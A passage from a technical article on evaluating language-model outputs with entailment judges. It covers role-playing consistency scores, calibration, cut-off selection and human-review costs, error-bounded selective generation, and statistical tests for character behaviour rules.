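| Showing the model similar past scenes | 56.01 | 12.0 | 68.86 | 37.7 |
| Profile that a language model summarised from the story | 56.91 | 13.8 | 72.25 | 44.5 |
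| Human-written profile | 58.33 | 16.7 | 71.28 | 42.6 |
| Rule tree | 60.82 | 21.6 | 77.71 | 55.4 |

On the Fandom benchmark, the model trained on past actions contradicted the reference more often than it matched it. It would have scored higher by giving a neutral output in every scene. Its lowest score was 34.92, on *JoJo's Bizarre Adventure*, where the model without a profile scored 54.66. Peng and colleagues suggest that training on the first half of a story made the model repeat similar actions in the second half.

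The other Fandom scores are between 55 and 61, which makes the methods look more alike than they are. The rule tree beats the human-written profile by 2.5 points, a modest but useful gain that means the gap between its entailment and contradiction rates is about five percentage points wider. However, even the rule tree is only 10.8 points above the always-neutral baseline, so its score of 60.82 does not mean 61% correct.

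Very different shares of the three verdicts can also produce the same score. At one extreme, a score of 60.82 could come from a dull but safe system, with 21.6% entailed actions, 78.4% neutral ones and no contradictions. At the other extreme, the system would have 60.8% entailed actions, no neutral ones and 39.2% contradictions, so it would be wrong in about two scenes out of five.

Vague predictions such as "Haruhi reacts" can also earn points without any knowledge of the character, so an experimenter should score a deliberately vague system too. If that system scores well above 50, vagueness may account for some of the points in the table.

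Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, even when they use the same scale. In Peng and Shang's 2025 study, a model without a profile scored 64.21 for main characters, higher than the rule tree's Fandom score in 2026, but the earlier benchmark covers only key actions.

*BOOKMARKS* (2026), a later role-playing study, has no neutral label. Its judge makes five yes-or-no decisions, each on whether a feature of the predicted action matches the reference. Each match is worth 100 points and each mismatch 0, and the score is the average, so a prediction with two matches scores 40. A missing feature therefore lowers the score as much as a wrong one.

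### Two systems with the same score

Suppose system A's actions are 30% entailed, 60% neutral and 10% contradicted, while system B's are 50%, 20% and 30%. Both score 60 on the role-playing scale. Other formulas rank them differently:

| Score | Credit for neutral | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Entailed share | 0 | 30% | 50% | B |
| Entailed share plus 0.30 of neutral share | 0.30 | 48% | 56% | B |
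| Role-playing scale | 0.50 | 60 | 60 | Tie |
| Share not contradicted | 1 | 90% | 70% | A |
| Entailed / (entailed + contradicted) | Left out | 75% | 62.5% | A |

B scores higher when λ is below 0.5, and A does when it is above. Someone who wants a character to do what it did in the story would probably choose B, while someone building a game in which an out-of-character action would spoil a scene might choose A.

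The ratio in the last row, which Peng and colleagues use to measure the accuracy of rules, leaves out neutral cases, so it can be based on very few. A system with 2 entailed actions, 98 neutral ones and no contradictions would score 100%, so the neutral share should be reported with the ratio.

A fair value for λ depends on what the neutral outputs contain. Half credit may be too low if a hand-sorted sample consists mostly of plausible added details, but it is too high if most of the sample is off topic.

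### Rewarding neutral verdicts

In creative writing, a neutral verdict can be the best result. *DialogueScript* (Schmidtová, Javorský and colleagues, 2022) generated film and theatre dialogue with three small language models, one each for positive, neutral and negative characters. The aim was a neutral verdict, as with the GPT-3 continuations, because entailment mostly signals repetition.

Their score is the average probability that the classifier assigns to "neutral" when it compares each sentence with all the sentences before it. Two versions of their system scored 0.47 and 0.46, compared with 0.40 for an ordinary GPT-2 model. People also rated the characters in the new scripts as more consistent, at 3.2 and 3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.7 for GPT-2.

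The score had a correlation of 0.50 with the human consistency ratings. The human evaluation used 12 excerpts from each of the three systems. If the correlation covers all 36 excerpts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the score is somewhat related to consistency but is a weak guide to any one script. Irrelevant lines, such as a sudden remark about the price of copper, also receive the maximum score.

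*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) measures how much replies differ from one another, so a contradiction scores +1 and an entailment −1. One version scores a neutral pair 0 and another scores it +1, because it was unclear whether neutral replies should count as diverse. A third version replaces the +1 and −1 with the classifier's probabilities, so that an uncertain verdict counts for less.

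A score that only penalises contradictions has a similar weakness, because a chatbot can avoid them by refusing to answer. *PICon* (2026), a method for questioning chatbots about their personas, therefore also measures cooperativeness, the share of turns with a substantive answer. It combines this with the share of answers that don't contradict earlier ones, using the harmonic mean:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2 \times \text{cooperativeness} \times \text{non-contradiction}}{\text{cooperativeness} + \text{non-contradiction}}$$

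A chatbot that answers 10% of questions and never contradicts itself would get 0.55 from an ordinary average but only 0.18 from this formula.

### Profiles with many irrelevant statements

Most statements in a long character profile are irrelevant to any given question. If a user asks a guitarist where she performs, her reply should draw on the statement about her concerts but needn't mention her childhood or her cat. *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing* (Peng and Shang, 2024) builds this distinction into the Active-Passive-Constraint (APC) score, under which a relevant, or "active", statement must entail the reply, while the reply must simply avoid contradicting an irrelevant, or "passive", one.

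For statement *i*, let *g*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that it is relevant to the question, *e*<sub>i</sub> the probability that it entails the reply and *c*<sub>i</sub> the probability that the two contradict each other. The score is the expected number of statements whose requirement the reply meets:

$$\text{APC} = \sum_i \left[g_i e_i + (1-g_i)(1-c_i)\right]$$

Suppose a profile has 2 relevant statements and 18 irrelevant ones. A reply that is neutral to all of them meets 18 of the 20 requirements without revealing anything about the character. Peng and Shang therefore subtract what such a reply would earn, which is the sum of (1 − *g*<sub>i</sub>). That leaves

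$$\Delta\text{APC} = \sum_i \left[g_i e_i - (1-g_i)c_i\right]$$

In words, the adjusted score is the expected number of relevant statements that entail the reply, minus the expected number of irrelevant statements that it contradicts. For this profile, assuming that the judge is certain of every verdict, the scores would be:

| Reply | APC score | Adjusted score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral to every statement | 18 | 0 |
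| Entailed by both relevant statements, neutral to the rest | 20 | 2 |
| Entailed by both relevant statements, contradicts one irrelevant statement | 19 | 1 |
| Contradicts both relevant statements, neutral to the rest | 18 | 0 |

The adjustment makes the difference between two methods easier to see without changing which one scores higher. With a 599-statement profile of Martin Luther King, GPT-4 scored 476.3 and ChatGPT 473.1 before the adjustment. After it, they scored 15.1 and 11.9.

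The last row of the table shows a flaw in the formula. Contradicting a relevant statement lowers the score no more than ignoring it does, because *c*<sub>i</sub> affects the score only through irrelevant statements. If the guitarist says that she has never performed, she loses the same credit as if she had changed the subject. Subtracting *c*<sub>i</sub> for every statement, relevant or not, would fix this.

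Requiring entailment can also be too strict. Unless the judge checks each claim separately, a good reply that combines two relevant statements may fail because neither statement entails all of it.

#### Agreement with human ratings

Peng and Shang compared the adjusted score with human ratings of seven role-playing methods, using three invented characters: Alice, an introverted guitarist; Bob, a rigorous professor; and Eve, a secretive spy. Because the characters were new, the language models could not have learned about them in training. People memorised each profile and rated answers to ten interview questions from 0 (the wrong character altogether) to 10 (completely faithful).

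The table gives the Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two scores rank the methods, where 100 means the same order. The alternative to the APC score was a single overall rating from a model given the same instructions as the human raters. Peng and Shang tested both approaches with GPT-4 and with DeBERTa models they had trained on GPT-4's output.

| Automatic score | Alice (8 statements) | Bob (19) | Eve (30) |
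|---|---:|---:|---:|
| APC, GPT-4 | 97.18 | 99.10 | 99.10 |
| APC, DeBERTa | 88.61 | 95.50 | 99.10 |
| Overall rating, GPT-4 | 92.42 | 86.27 | 81.40 |
| Overall rating, DeBERTa | 81.40 | 69.91 | 54.57 |

As the profiles grew longer, the overall rating agreed less well with people, while the APC score's agreement stayed steady. Peng and Shang found that a model giving an overall rating tended to reward a reply for some correct information, even if the reply left out something important or contradicted another part of the profile. Checking one statement at a time makes these faults easier to catch.

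These correlations are high, but each compares only seven averages. One of the seven methods had no profile and was easy to place last. Three others had gone through extra training to raise an APC score, which also raised their human ratings. The correlations therefore show that the score can rank methods of clearly different quality, but not how well it would rank two replies to the same question.

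The score also gives every statement equal weight. If a profile mentions Alice's shyness in three places, contradicting it lowers the score three times as much as contradicting a fact that appears once. Peng and Shang acknowledge this problem and suggest weighting statements by their importance and by how often the profile repeats them.

### Differences that equal verdicts hide

Two actions with the same verdict can differ greatly in quality. In the film scene, "Haruhi decides the film needs more people" and "Haruhi leaps up and vows to find Nagato an army of minions" could both count as entailed and earn 100 points. The second is much closer to the reference action and sounds more like Haruhi.

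For this reason, the 2025 role-playing study by Peng and Shang included a preference test. People saw the reference action and two responses, and chose the better response or declared a tie. They judged five scenes for each character. A language model judged all the scenes, comparing each pair of responses in both orders. If the order changed its choice, the result counted as a tie.

The main method in that study converts a written profile into a program whose if-then rules select the information the role-playing model receives about each scene. Both people and the language model preferred responses produced with the program to those produced with the original profile, and the program also had the higher verdict score (68.38 against 65.98 for main characters). Selecting relevant passages from the profile had a small advantage in verdict score, but the preference test did not support it.

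The averages hide large differences in results between characters. With ties removed, the program won 81% of comparisons for Sansa in *A Game of Thrones* but only 32% for Winry in *Fullmetal Alchemist*. Peng and Shang suggest that rules suit calculating characters whose behaviour depends on the situation, while a written profile better conveys emotional ones.

In the 2026 study, Peng and colleagues also tested preferences in 200 new opening scenes, which had no reference actions to judge against. They wrote the scenes and had the characters interact for ten turns. People preferred the version with rule trees in 39.0% of cases and the version with human-written profiles in 27.5%. This supports the ranking of the two methods on the Fandom benchmark.

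### Reporting all three shares

A study should publish the entailed, neutral and contradicted shares for every system, whichever headline score it uses. Readers can calculate most other scores from these shares, but they cannot recover the shares from a single average.

The shares also determine the margin of error. On the role-playing scale, the standard deviation of the points for one action is

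$$50\sqrt{E + C - (E-C)^2}$$

Systems A and B both score 60, but their standard deviations are 30 and 43.6. With 200 independent scenes each, the 95% margins are ±4.2 points for A and ±6.0 points for B. B's score is less certain because more of its actions earn either 0 or 100.

Reporting contradictions separately can also help find their cause. In the study of simulated web users by Li and colleagues, the judge found 329 contradictions. Just over half came from expert users who were supposed to want every detail but asked for a brief answer, a specific fault that a designer could try to fix. Li and colleagues also found that contradictions did not explain the drop in their main results, since removing the affected conversations changed the average only from −0.248 to −0.249.

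## Setting a cut-off for a single verdict

An average describes a whole system, but some decisions concern a single output. A game either shows a character's line or has the model write another, and a news site either publishes a summary or holds it back. If the judge gives probabilities, a developer can accept outputs whose probability of entailment is above a cut-off and reject the rest.

One common default is to accept the output if "entailed" is the most probable label. Another is to accept it if the probability of entailment is above 0.5. These can disagree because, with three labels, the most probable one may have a probability barely above a third. For example, an output with probabilities of 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction passes the first test but fails the second.

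Neither default reflects how much harm each kind of error does. Publishing a false summary of a drug's side effects is much worse than discarding an accurate one, whereas showing an odd line in a game does little harm. A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense only if the probabilities are accurate and both kinds of error are equally harmful.

The same cut-off can also produce different errors on different data. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five judges, all with a cut-off of 0.5, on 11 datasets of claims that people had checked against documents. On one set of long answers, Bespoke-7B accepted 92% of supported claims and rejected 79% of unsupported ones. On another set, it accepted 53% of supported claims and rejected 67% of unsupported ones. GPT-4-turbo had about the same balanced accuracy on that second set, roughly 60%, but it accepted more of the supported claims (68%) and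 rejected fewer of the unsupported ones (53%).

### Whether the probabilities are accurate

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outputs are really supported. Of all the outputs to which it gives a probability of 0.8, 80% should be supported, and the same should hold for every other value:

$$P(\text{supported} \mid p = t) = t$$

Calibration is different from the ability to tell supported outputs from unsupported ones. A judge that gives every supported output 0.52 and every unsupported one 0.51 separates them perfectly, with an AUC of 100%, but its probabilities are wrong. If 70% of outputs are supported, a judge that gives all of them 0.7 is calibrated but can't separate them at all.

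To test calibration, an experimenter can group labelled outputs by probability and compare each group's average with the share that people call supported. Here is an invented example with 1,000 outputs:

| Judge's probability | Outputs | Average probability | Share supported | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.2 | 300 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Above 0.8 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

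The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.12. This judge is overconfident, since its probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the true label, which is 1 for a supported output and 0 for an unsupported one. However, it also depends on how well the judge separates the two kinds of output, so a poor Brier score does not necessarily mean poor calibration.

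*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) applied both measures to methods for finding false claims in long answers. One method samples ten more answers to the same prompt, uses an NLI classifier to estimate the probability that each one entails the claim, and averages those probabilities. Most methods had a calibration error above 0.1. The classifier may not be the main cause, because a falsehood that the language model repeats in all ten answers will get a high score even if every NLI verdict is right.

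Assuming that a judge's confidence is calibrated can fail badly. In an experiment in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), GPT-4 was the judge, and its accepted verdicts were meant to agree with people at least 85% of the time. The simplest method accepted a verdict if GPT-4's confidence was at least 0.85. On two of the four datasets, this method missed the target in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

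Labelled data can correct the probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by a number *T* before the softmax step, using the *T* that best fits the labels. In *BiCon-Gate*, Park and Zubiaga (2026) found that their NLI classifier needed a *T* of 4.96 on a set of dialogues, which means that its original probabilities were far too extreme. With the same *T*, the probability of neutral for the umbrella hypothesis from the first section falls from 0.786 to 0.438. Neutral is still the most probable label but no longer passes a cut-off of 0.5.

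Two other methods work on any score, even one that isn't a probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts the score *s* into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 s)}}$$

Isotonic regression fits the labels as closely as possible with a curve that never falls. It can take more shapes than Platt's curve, but is more likely to follow chance patterns in a small sample.

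### Choosing a cut-off on labelled data

Labelled data can also be used to choose a cut-off directly:

1. Have people label a random sample of the kind of output that the judge will face.
2. Set half of the sample aside.
3. Try many cut-offs on the other half, and keep the one that does best on the measure that matters.
4. Report how it does on the half set aside, because the winner of many trials usually owes something to luck.

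Godbole and Jia found that the choice of measure in step 3 can make the result better or worse than the default. Their tuning experiment was much narrower than their main test. It covered one judge, Bespoke-7B, and the four parts of one dataset, RAGTruth, which contains text that six language models wrote from supplied sources. They wanted the judge's verdicts to give the right share of unsupported claims for each model, so they tuned the cut-off on one model's claims and applied it to the other five. The table gives the average error in that share, in percentage points.

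| Type of text | Cut-off of 0.5 | Tuned for the right share | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions (MARCO) | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses (Yelp) | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning the cut-off for balanced accuracy made the reported share of unsupported claims less accurate every time. Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, however rare one of them is. Suppose 10% of claims are unsupported and the judge is right about 90% of each kind. It will flag 9% of all claims correctly and another 9% by mistake, so it will report 18% instead of 10%. Tuning for the right share makes the two kinds of error cancel out in the total, but the judge can still flag the wrong claims. This method is therefore better suited to measuring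 a system's error rate than to deciding which summary to publish.

The labelled outputs also need to include enough bad ones. When Godbole and Jia tuned the cut-off for balanced accuracy on claims from GPT-3.5-turbo, which made the fewest errors of the models, the average error on the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries rose to 37.0 points. When they tuned it for the right share on the same claims, the error was 2.3 points.

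### Moving a cut-off to new data

Bouchard and colleagues tested whether a cut-off chosen on one dataset works on another, using claims that a Llama 4 model made in biographies and in answers about science and geography. With the entailment-based method, a cut-off tuned on biographies gave an F1 of 0.840 on other biographies, while one tuned on the science and geography answers gave 0.812. On the science and geography answers, the F1 fell from 0.844 with a cut-off tuned on such answers to 0.829 with one tuned on biographies. They conclude that cut-offs for claims transfer well.

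About 69% of the claims in the biographies were correct, so accepting every claim would give an F1 of about 0.81. Although the losses were small, the transferred cut-off therefore lost nearly all the benefit of tuning. Another method, which checks claims by turning them into questions, had about the same F1 as accepting every claim on both datasets, even though it seemed to transfer perfectly.

A cut-off tuned for one scoring method is even less likely to work with another. When Bouchard and colleagues applied a cut-off tuned for a measure of text similarity to sentence entailment scores, the F1 fell as low as 0.209, compared with 0.699 for a cut-off tuned on the entailment scores. The two methods distribute their scores differently, so the same cut-off can be strict for one and lenient for the other.

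The judge that ranks outputs best may not have the cut-off that transfers best to new data. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, took nine of the datasets from *TRUE*, fitted a Platt curve for each judge on eight of them and tested it on the ninth. The 11-billion-parameter NLI model had the highest AUC and an average accuracy of 74.0%, but the question-based method had the highest average accuracy, at 75.0%. Opitz suggests that a cut-off that works on other datasets is harder to find for the NLI model because its scores bunch near 0 and 1. Replacing the Platt curve with isotonic regression or a plain cut-off made almost no difference on average.

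A fixed cut-off can also have no effect. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that reconsiders an unsupported verdict if an NLI classifier finds evidence with an entailment score of at least 0.85. On one dataset, this changed 59 of Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts but none of Gemma 2 9B's, because the highest score among Gemma's 122 eligible cases was 0.71. There may have been no strong evidence to find, in which case leaving Gemma's verdicts unchanged was right. But a developer who never looked at the scores would not know that the check had changed nothing.

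### How base rates affect the verdicts

In Opitz's results for one set of summaries, BLEU, an old measure that counts shared word sequences, had an accuracy of 89.8%, although its AUC was 49.3%, no better than guessing. Three other methods had exactly the same accuracy, so the figure probably shows only that all four rejected every summary in a set where about 90% were bad.

How far to trust a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are unsupported. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of supported outputs and flags 90% of unsupported ones. In 1,000 outputs of which half are unsupported, it flags 450 correctly and 50 by mistake, so 90% of its flags are right. If only 5% are unsupported, the same judge flags 45 of the 50 unsupported outputs and 95 of the 950 supported ones, so only 32% of its 140 flags are right.

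| Unsupported outputs | Flags that are right | Accepted outputs that are unsupported |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |

As a language model improves, a larger share of the outputs that the judge flags will be false alarms, even though the outputs it accepts become more reliable. Deleting every flagged output may then do more harm than good, but having a person review them may still be worthwhile.

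A change in base rate also spoils calibration, but a simple formula can restore it. Let π be the share of supported outputs in the labelled data and π′ the share in the new data. The corrected probability *p*′ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a judge calibrated on an even mix of supported and unsupported outputs gives an output a 0.20 probability of being supported, which is odds of 0.25. In a collection where 95% of outputs are supported, the odds are 19 times as high, or 4.75, and the probability is 0.83. A score that justified rejecting an output in the labelled data now means the output is probably supported. The formula assumes that only the mix has changed, so that the judge's scores for supported outputs are distributed the same way in both collections, as are its scores for unsupported ones. It will not help if the new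 outputs are about a different subject on which the judge is less accurate.

### Costs and human review

With calibrated probabilities, the cut-offs follow from the costs. Suppose that accepting an unsupported output costs 10, rejecting a supported one costs 4, and having a person review an output costs 1. If *p* is the probability that the output is supported, the expected costs are:

- Accept: 10(1 − *p*)
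- Reject: 4*p*
- Review: 1

Accepting has a lower expected loss than review when 10(1 − *p*) < 1, which means *p* is above 0.9. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than review when 4*p* < 1, which means *p* is below 0.25. A person should review cases where *p* is between 0.25 and 0.9.

| Probability of support | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of review | Best choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
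| 0.95 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1 | Review |
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 1 | Reject |

More generally, if a wrong acceptance costs *a*, a wrong rejection costs *b* and a review costs *r*, the upper cut-off is 1 − *r*/*a* and the lower one is *r*/*b*. Without review, there is a single cut-off at *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.71 in this example and 0.5 only when the two errors cost the same. Review is worthwhile only if it costs less than *ab*/(*a* + *b*), or 2.86 here. Above that, the lower cut-off exceeds the upper one, so no range is left for review.

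These calculations assume that the reviewer is always right and that the judge's probabilities are calibrated. If reviewers make mistakes, the expected cost of those mistakes has to be added to *r*. The overconfident judge in the earlier example gave half of the outputs an average probability of 0.96, but only 80% of those were supported. Accepting one of them would therefore cost 2 on average, twice as much as a review.

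For a summary, *p* is the probability of entailment, while for dialogue it can also include the probability of neutral.

### Limiting the error rate among accepted outputs

Sometimes it is unclear how bad each kind of error is, but there is a limit on what share of accepted outputs may be wrong. Suppose a cut-off accepts 200 outputs from a labelled sample and 10 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could be higher. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the highest true rate at which 10 or fewer errors would still occur 5% of the time, which is 8.3%. This cut-off meets a limit of 10% with 95% confidence, but not a limit of 5%. Even with no errors, it takes 59 accepted outputs to show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

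*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this bound to language models that judge factual answers without a reference answer. If the judge's confidence is high enough, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise, the judge tries again with the results of a web search, and if its confidence is still too low, the system leaves the case for a person. Each attempt has its own cut-off, and the method picks the pair of cut-offs that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the bound below the limit. With a limit of 20%, one judge settled about 45% of the cases in a set of trivia questions without a search.

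The bound is valid for a pair of cut-offs fixed in advance, but this method tries many pairs and may pick one that passed by chance. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version, which divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, each must pass at the 0.005% level. A simpler remedy is to choose the cut-offs on one half of the labelled data and calculate the bound on the other.

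#### Selective generation

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, use entailment to decide whether an answer is right. In their system, a language model either answers a question or replies "I don't know". An answer is correct if it entails the reference answer, so the generated answer is the premise. "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton" passes even though the reference gives his full name. The method works as follows:

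1. People label whether generated answers entail the reference answers. There were 7,374 labelled answers from Alpaca-7B and 4,595 from GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a fifth of each set kept for testing.
2. A DeBERTa classifier gives each unlabelled answer an entailment score, which is 1 minus the probability of contradiction. Answers above a cut-off get the provisional label "entailed". The human labels show how often such labels are wrong, and the method sets the cut-off to limit those errors.
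3. Each answer also gets two confidence scores. One is the probability that the language model gave to its own wording. The other is the average entailment score when other answers to the same question are the premise and this answer is the hypothesis.
4. The method looks for cut-offs on one or both confidence scores that keep the estimated error rate among the returned answers within the limit.
5. The system returns the answers that pass and replies "I don't know" to the other questions.

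Step 4 has to allow for mistakes in the provisional labels. The true error rate is the share of answers labelled "not entailed", plus the share wrongly labelled "entailed", minus the share wrongly labelled "not entailed". If these shares are 12%, 5% and 3%, the error rate is 14%. The exact shares are unknown, so the method uses a high estimate for the two it adds and a low estimate for the one it subtracts. It then combines the result with a bound from the human labels.

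In the main experiment, the error limit was 25% and the permitted chance of failure was 2%. The method guarantees that, for at least 98% of the calibration sets that might have been drawn, the true error rate among returned answers is no higher than the bound it reports. If no cut-off can meet the limit, the method reports the lowest bound it can find, which may be above 25%. The guarantee applies to the returned answers as a group and does not mean that each one has a 75% chance of being right.

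GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73% of the questions with an error rate of 15.9%, while Alpaca-7B answered only 32% with an error rate of 6.9%. Both error rates are well below the limit, so the method withheld more answers than the limit required. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound is needed, especially for Alpaca.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled and future cases are independent draws from the same source. This assumption fails if users start asking about other subjects or the developer updates the language model. The guarantee also treats the human labels as the truth. In one case, the study counts an answer as correct that says a film about Benjamin Button came out in 2008, while the reference gives 25 December 2008. By a strict standard, the pair is neutral because the year does not entail the full date.

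#### The problem with neutral outputs

A score of 1 minus the probability of contradiction gives full credit to neutral answers. Suppose the answer to the question about Draco Malfoy is "Tom Felton was born in England". The classifier might give it 0.02 for entailment, 0.95 for neutral and 0.03 for contradiction. The score would then be 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, although the sentence doesn't answer the question.

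The guarantee still holds because the human labels mark such answers as errors. If there are many of them, the method has to set stricter cut-offs or report a higher bound. A developer who uses the score with a fixed cut-off and no labelled data has no such guarantee. Bouchard and colleagues compared the two scores on claims from five language models and two datasets. The probability of entailment separated true claims from false ones better than 1 minus the probability of contradiction in all ten combinations.

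### An acceptance gate for rewritten claims

Park and Zubiaga's BiCon-Gate accepts or rejects rewritten claims before a fact-checking system uses them. Claims in conversation are often hard to check because they contain pronouns, as in "He recorded it in 1956". The system replaces the pronouns with names from earlier in the conversation, such as Elvis and "Heartbreak Hotel", but it may choose the wrong name. If the gate rejects the rewritten claim, the system keeps the original.

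An NLI classifier compares the rewritten claim with the original and its context in both directions. Let *e* be the lower of the two entailment probabilities, *c* the higher of the two contradiction probabilities, and *sim* the similarity of the two claims according to a separate model. The gate's score is

$$s = 0.4e + 0.2\,\text{sim} + 0.4(1 - c)$$

Park and Zubiaga fixed the weights in advance and tried cut-offs from 0.20 to 1.00 on validation data. They chose 0.50 for finding evidence and 0.70 for checking the claim against it. The difference matters for neutral rewrites, because the last term raises the score when there is no contradiction, even if there is no entailment either. A rewrite with an *e* of 0.1, a *c* of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.04 + 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.58. It passes at 0.50, even though the classifier finds almost no entailment, but fails at 0.70.

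At a cut-off of 0.50, the gate accepted 53% of the rewrites and barely changed how much evidence the system found. At 0.70, it accepted 47% and improved the fact-checking. The table gives the average F1 across the three possible verdicts, as a percentage.

| Claims used | With the correct evidence supplied | With evidence the system found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 61.09 | 22.60 |
| Always rewritten | 61.85 | 20.73 |
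| Rewritten if the gate accepts | 62.93 | 23.22 |

When the system had to find its own evidence, rewriting every claim made the results worse, but using the gate improved them slightly. All the results come from one dataset, and Park and Zubiaga warn that the cut-offs may need retuning on others.

They also tried the gate on freer rewrites, which a language model produced in a single step. The gate accepted only 0.92% of them, but fact-checking accuracy still fell by 0.44 percentage points compared with the original claims. If both figures are right, about half of the accepted rewrites turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

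## Accepting or rejecting a behavioural rule from many verdicts

An experimenter can judge a single output by comparing one probability with a cut-off. Testing a general rule about a character produces a verdict for every recorded action, and the experimenter has to decide from the counts whether to keep the rule, drop it or limit it to certain scenes.

Peng and colleagues make this decision for every branch of their rule trees, called Codified Decision Trees. Each proposed rule has a condition and a behaviour. The condition is a yes-or-no question about the scene, such as whether the club is planning something new. The behaviour is a general statement, such as "Haruhi hands out tasks without asking anyone".

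### How a tree grows

The tree starts as a single node, the root, which holds every scene-action pair from the first half of the character's story. The method then follows these steps:

1. Sort the pairs into at most eight groups of similar scenes and actions, with at least 16 pairs in each.
2. Have GPT-4.1 read each group and propose three rules.
3. Have the judge compare each behaviour with every action at the node, whatever the scene. If rule accuracy reaches 0.75, keep the behaviour for all scenes at that node, without its condition.
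4. If rule accuracy is lower, pick out the scenes where the condition holds and recalculate it from those alone. If it is now above 0.75, keep the behaviour for those scenes. If it is below 0.50, drop the rule.
5. If it is in between, open a new branch that contains only the scenes where the condition holds, and start again from step 1.

Three limits stop the tree from growing indefinitely. A condition can start a branch only if it holds in less than 75% of the scenes at the node above. A branch needs at least 16 pairs to grow, and the maximum depth is 4.

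The new branch starts empty because the rule that led to it supplies only its condition, so GPT-4.1 has to propose new behaviours from the smaller set of scenes. It receives the conditions and rules from the path to the branch, which helps it avoid repeating them. During role-play, the model playing the character is given the rules from every branch whose conditions fit the scene.

Scenes from the same episode look alike even when they prompt different behaviour, so in step 1 Peng and colleagues give a language model each scene followed by the words "Thus, Haruhi decides to". They measure how similar two scenes are by comparing the model's internal states at the last word, which reflect the verbs that might come next.

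### Two rules with different evidence

The two measures of a rule differ only in whether they count neutral verdicts. If *n*<sub>E</sub>, *n*<sub>N</sub> and *n*<sub>C</sub> are the numbers of entailed, neutral and contradicted verdicts, then

$$\text{rule accuracy} = \frac{n_E}{n_E + n_C} \qquad \text{rule usability} = \frac{n_E}{n_E + n_N + n_C}$$

Suppose that the judge compares two invented rules with 100 actions each:

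| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entailed | 6 | 60 |
| Contradicted | 2 | 25 |
| Neutral | 92 | 15 |
| Rule accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Rule usability | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 95% interval for rule accuracy | 0.41 to 0.93 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| Result of the first test | Passes | Does not pass |

Rule A passes with only eight relevant verdicts. Rule B describes ten times as many actions but misses the threshold by four points, so it goes to the second test. It will pass there if its 25 exceptions mostly fall outside its condition. Otherwise, its behaviour may disappear from the tree, even though the rule fits most of what the character does.

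The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For an observed accuracy *p* based on *m* non-neutral verdicts, the limits are

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{m} + \dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{m}}$$

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The ordinary margin of error works badly with so few verdicts. It would put rule A between 0.45 and 1.05, although accuracy can't exceed 1. For a rule with three entailed verdicts and no contradictions, it would give a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.44 to 1.

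*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on yes-or-no data with samples of 15 to 100. The 95% Wilson interval contained the true value 95.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the common *t*-interval and 82.5% for the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. With samples of 15, the rates were 95.6%, 72.2% and 69.4%.

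Even the Wilson interval is too narrow if the verdicts are not independent. Neighbouring Fandom scenes overlap, and if Haruhi gives five orders in one meeting, the judge may return five entailed verdicts for one event. Suppose rule B's 85 non-neutral verdicts come in runs of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each run. The standard correction reduces them to 85 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 28 independent verdicts, which widens the interval to between 0.52 and 0.84.

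The interval also doesn't account for the judge's mistakes, which affect rule A much more than rule B. If 4% of the neutral verdicts are really contradictions, rule A has nearly four more counterexamples and its accuracy falls to 0.51. Rule B's accuracy falls only from 0.71 to 0.70.

### Rules that pass by luck

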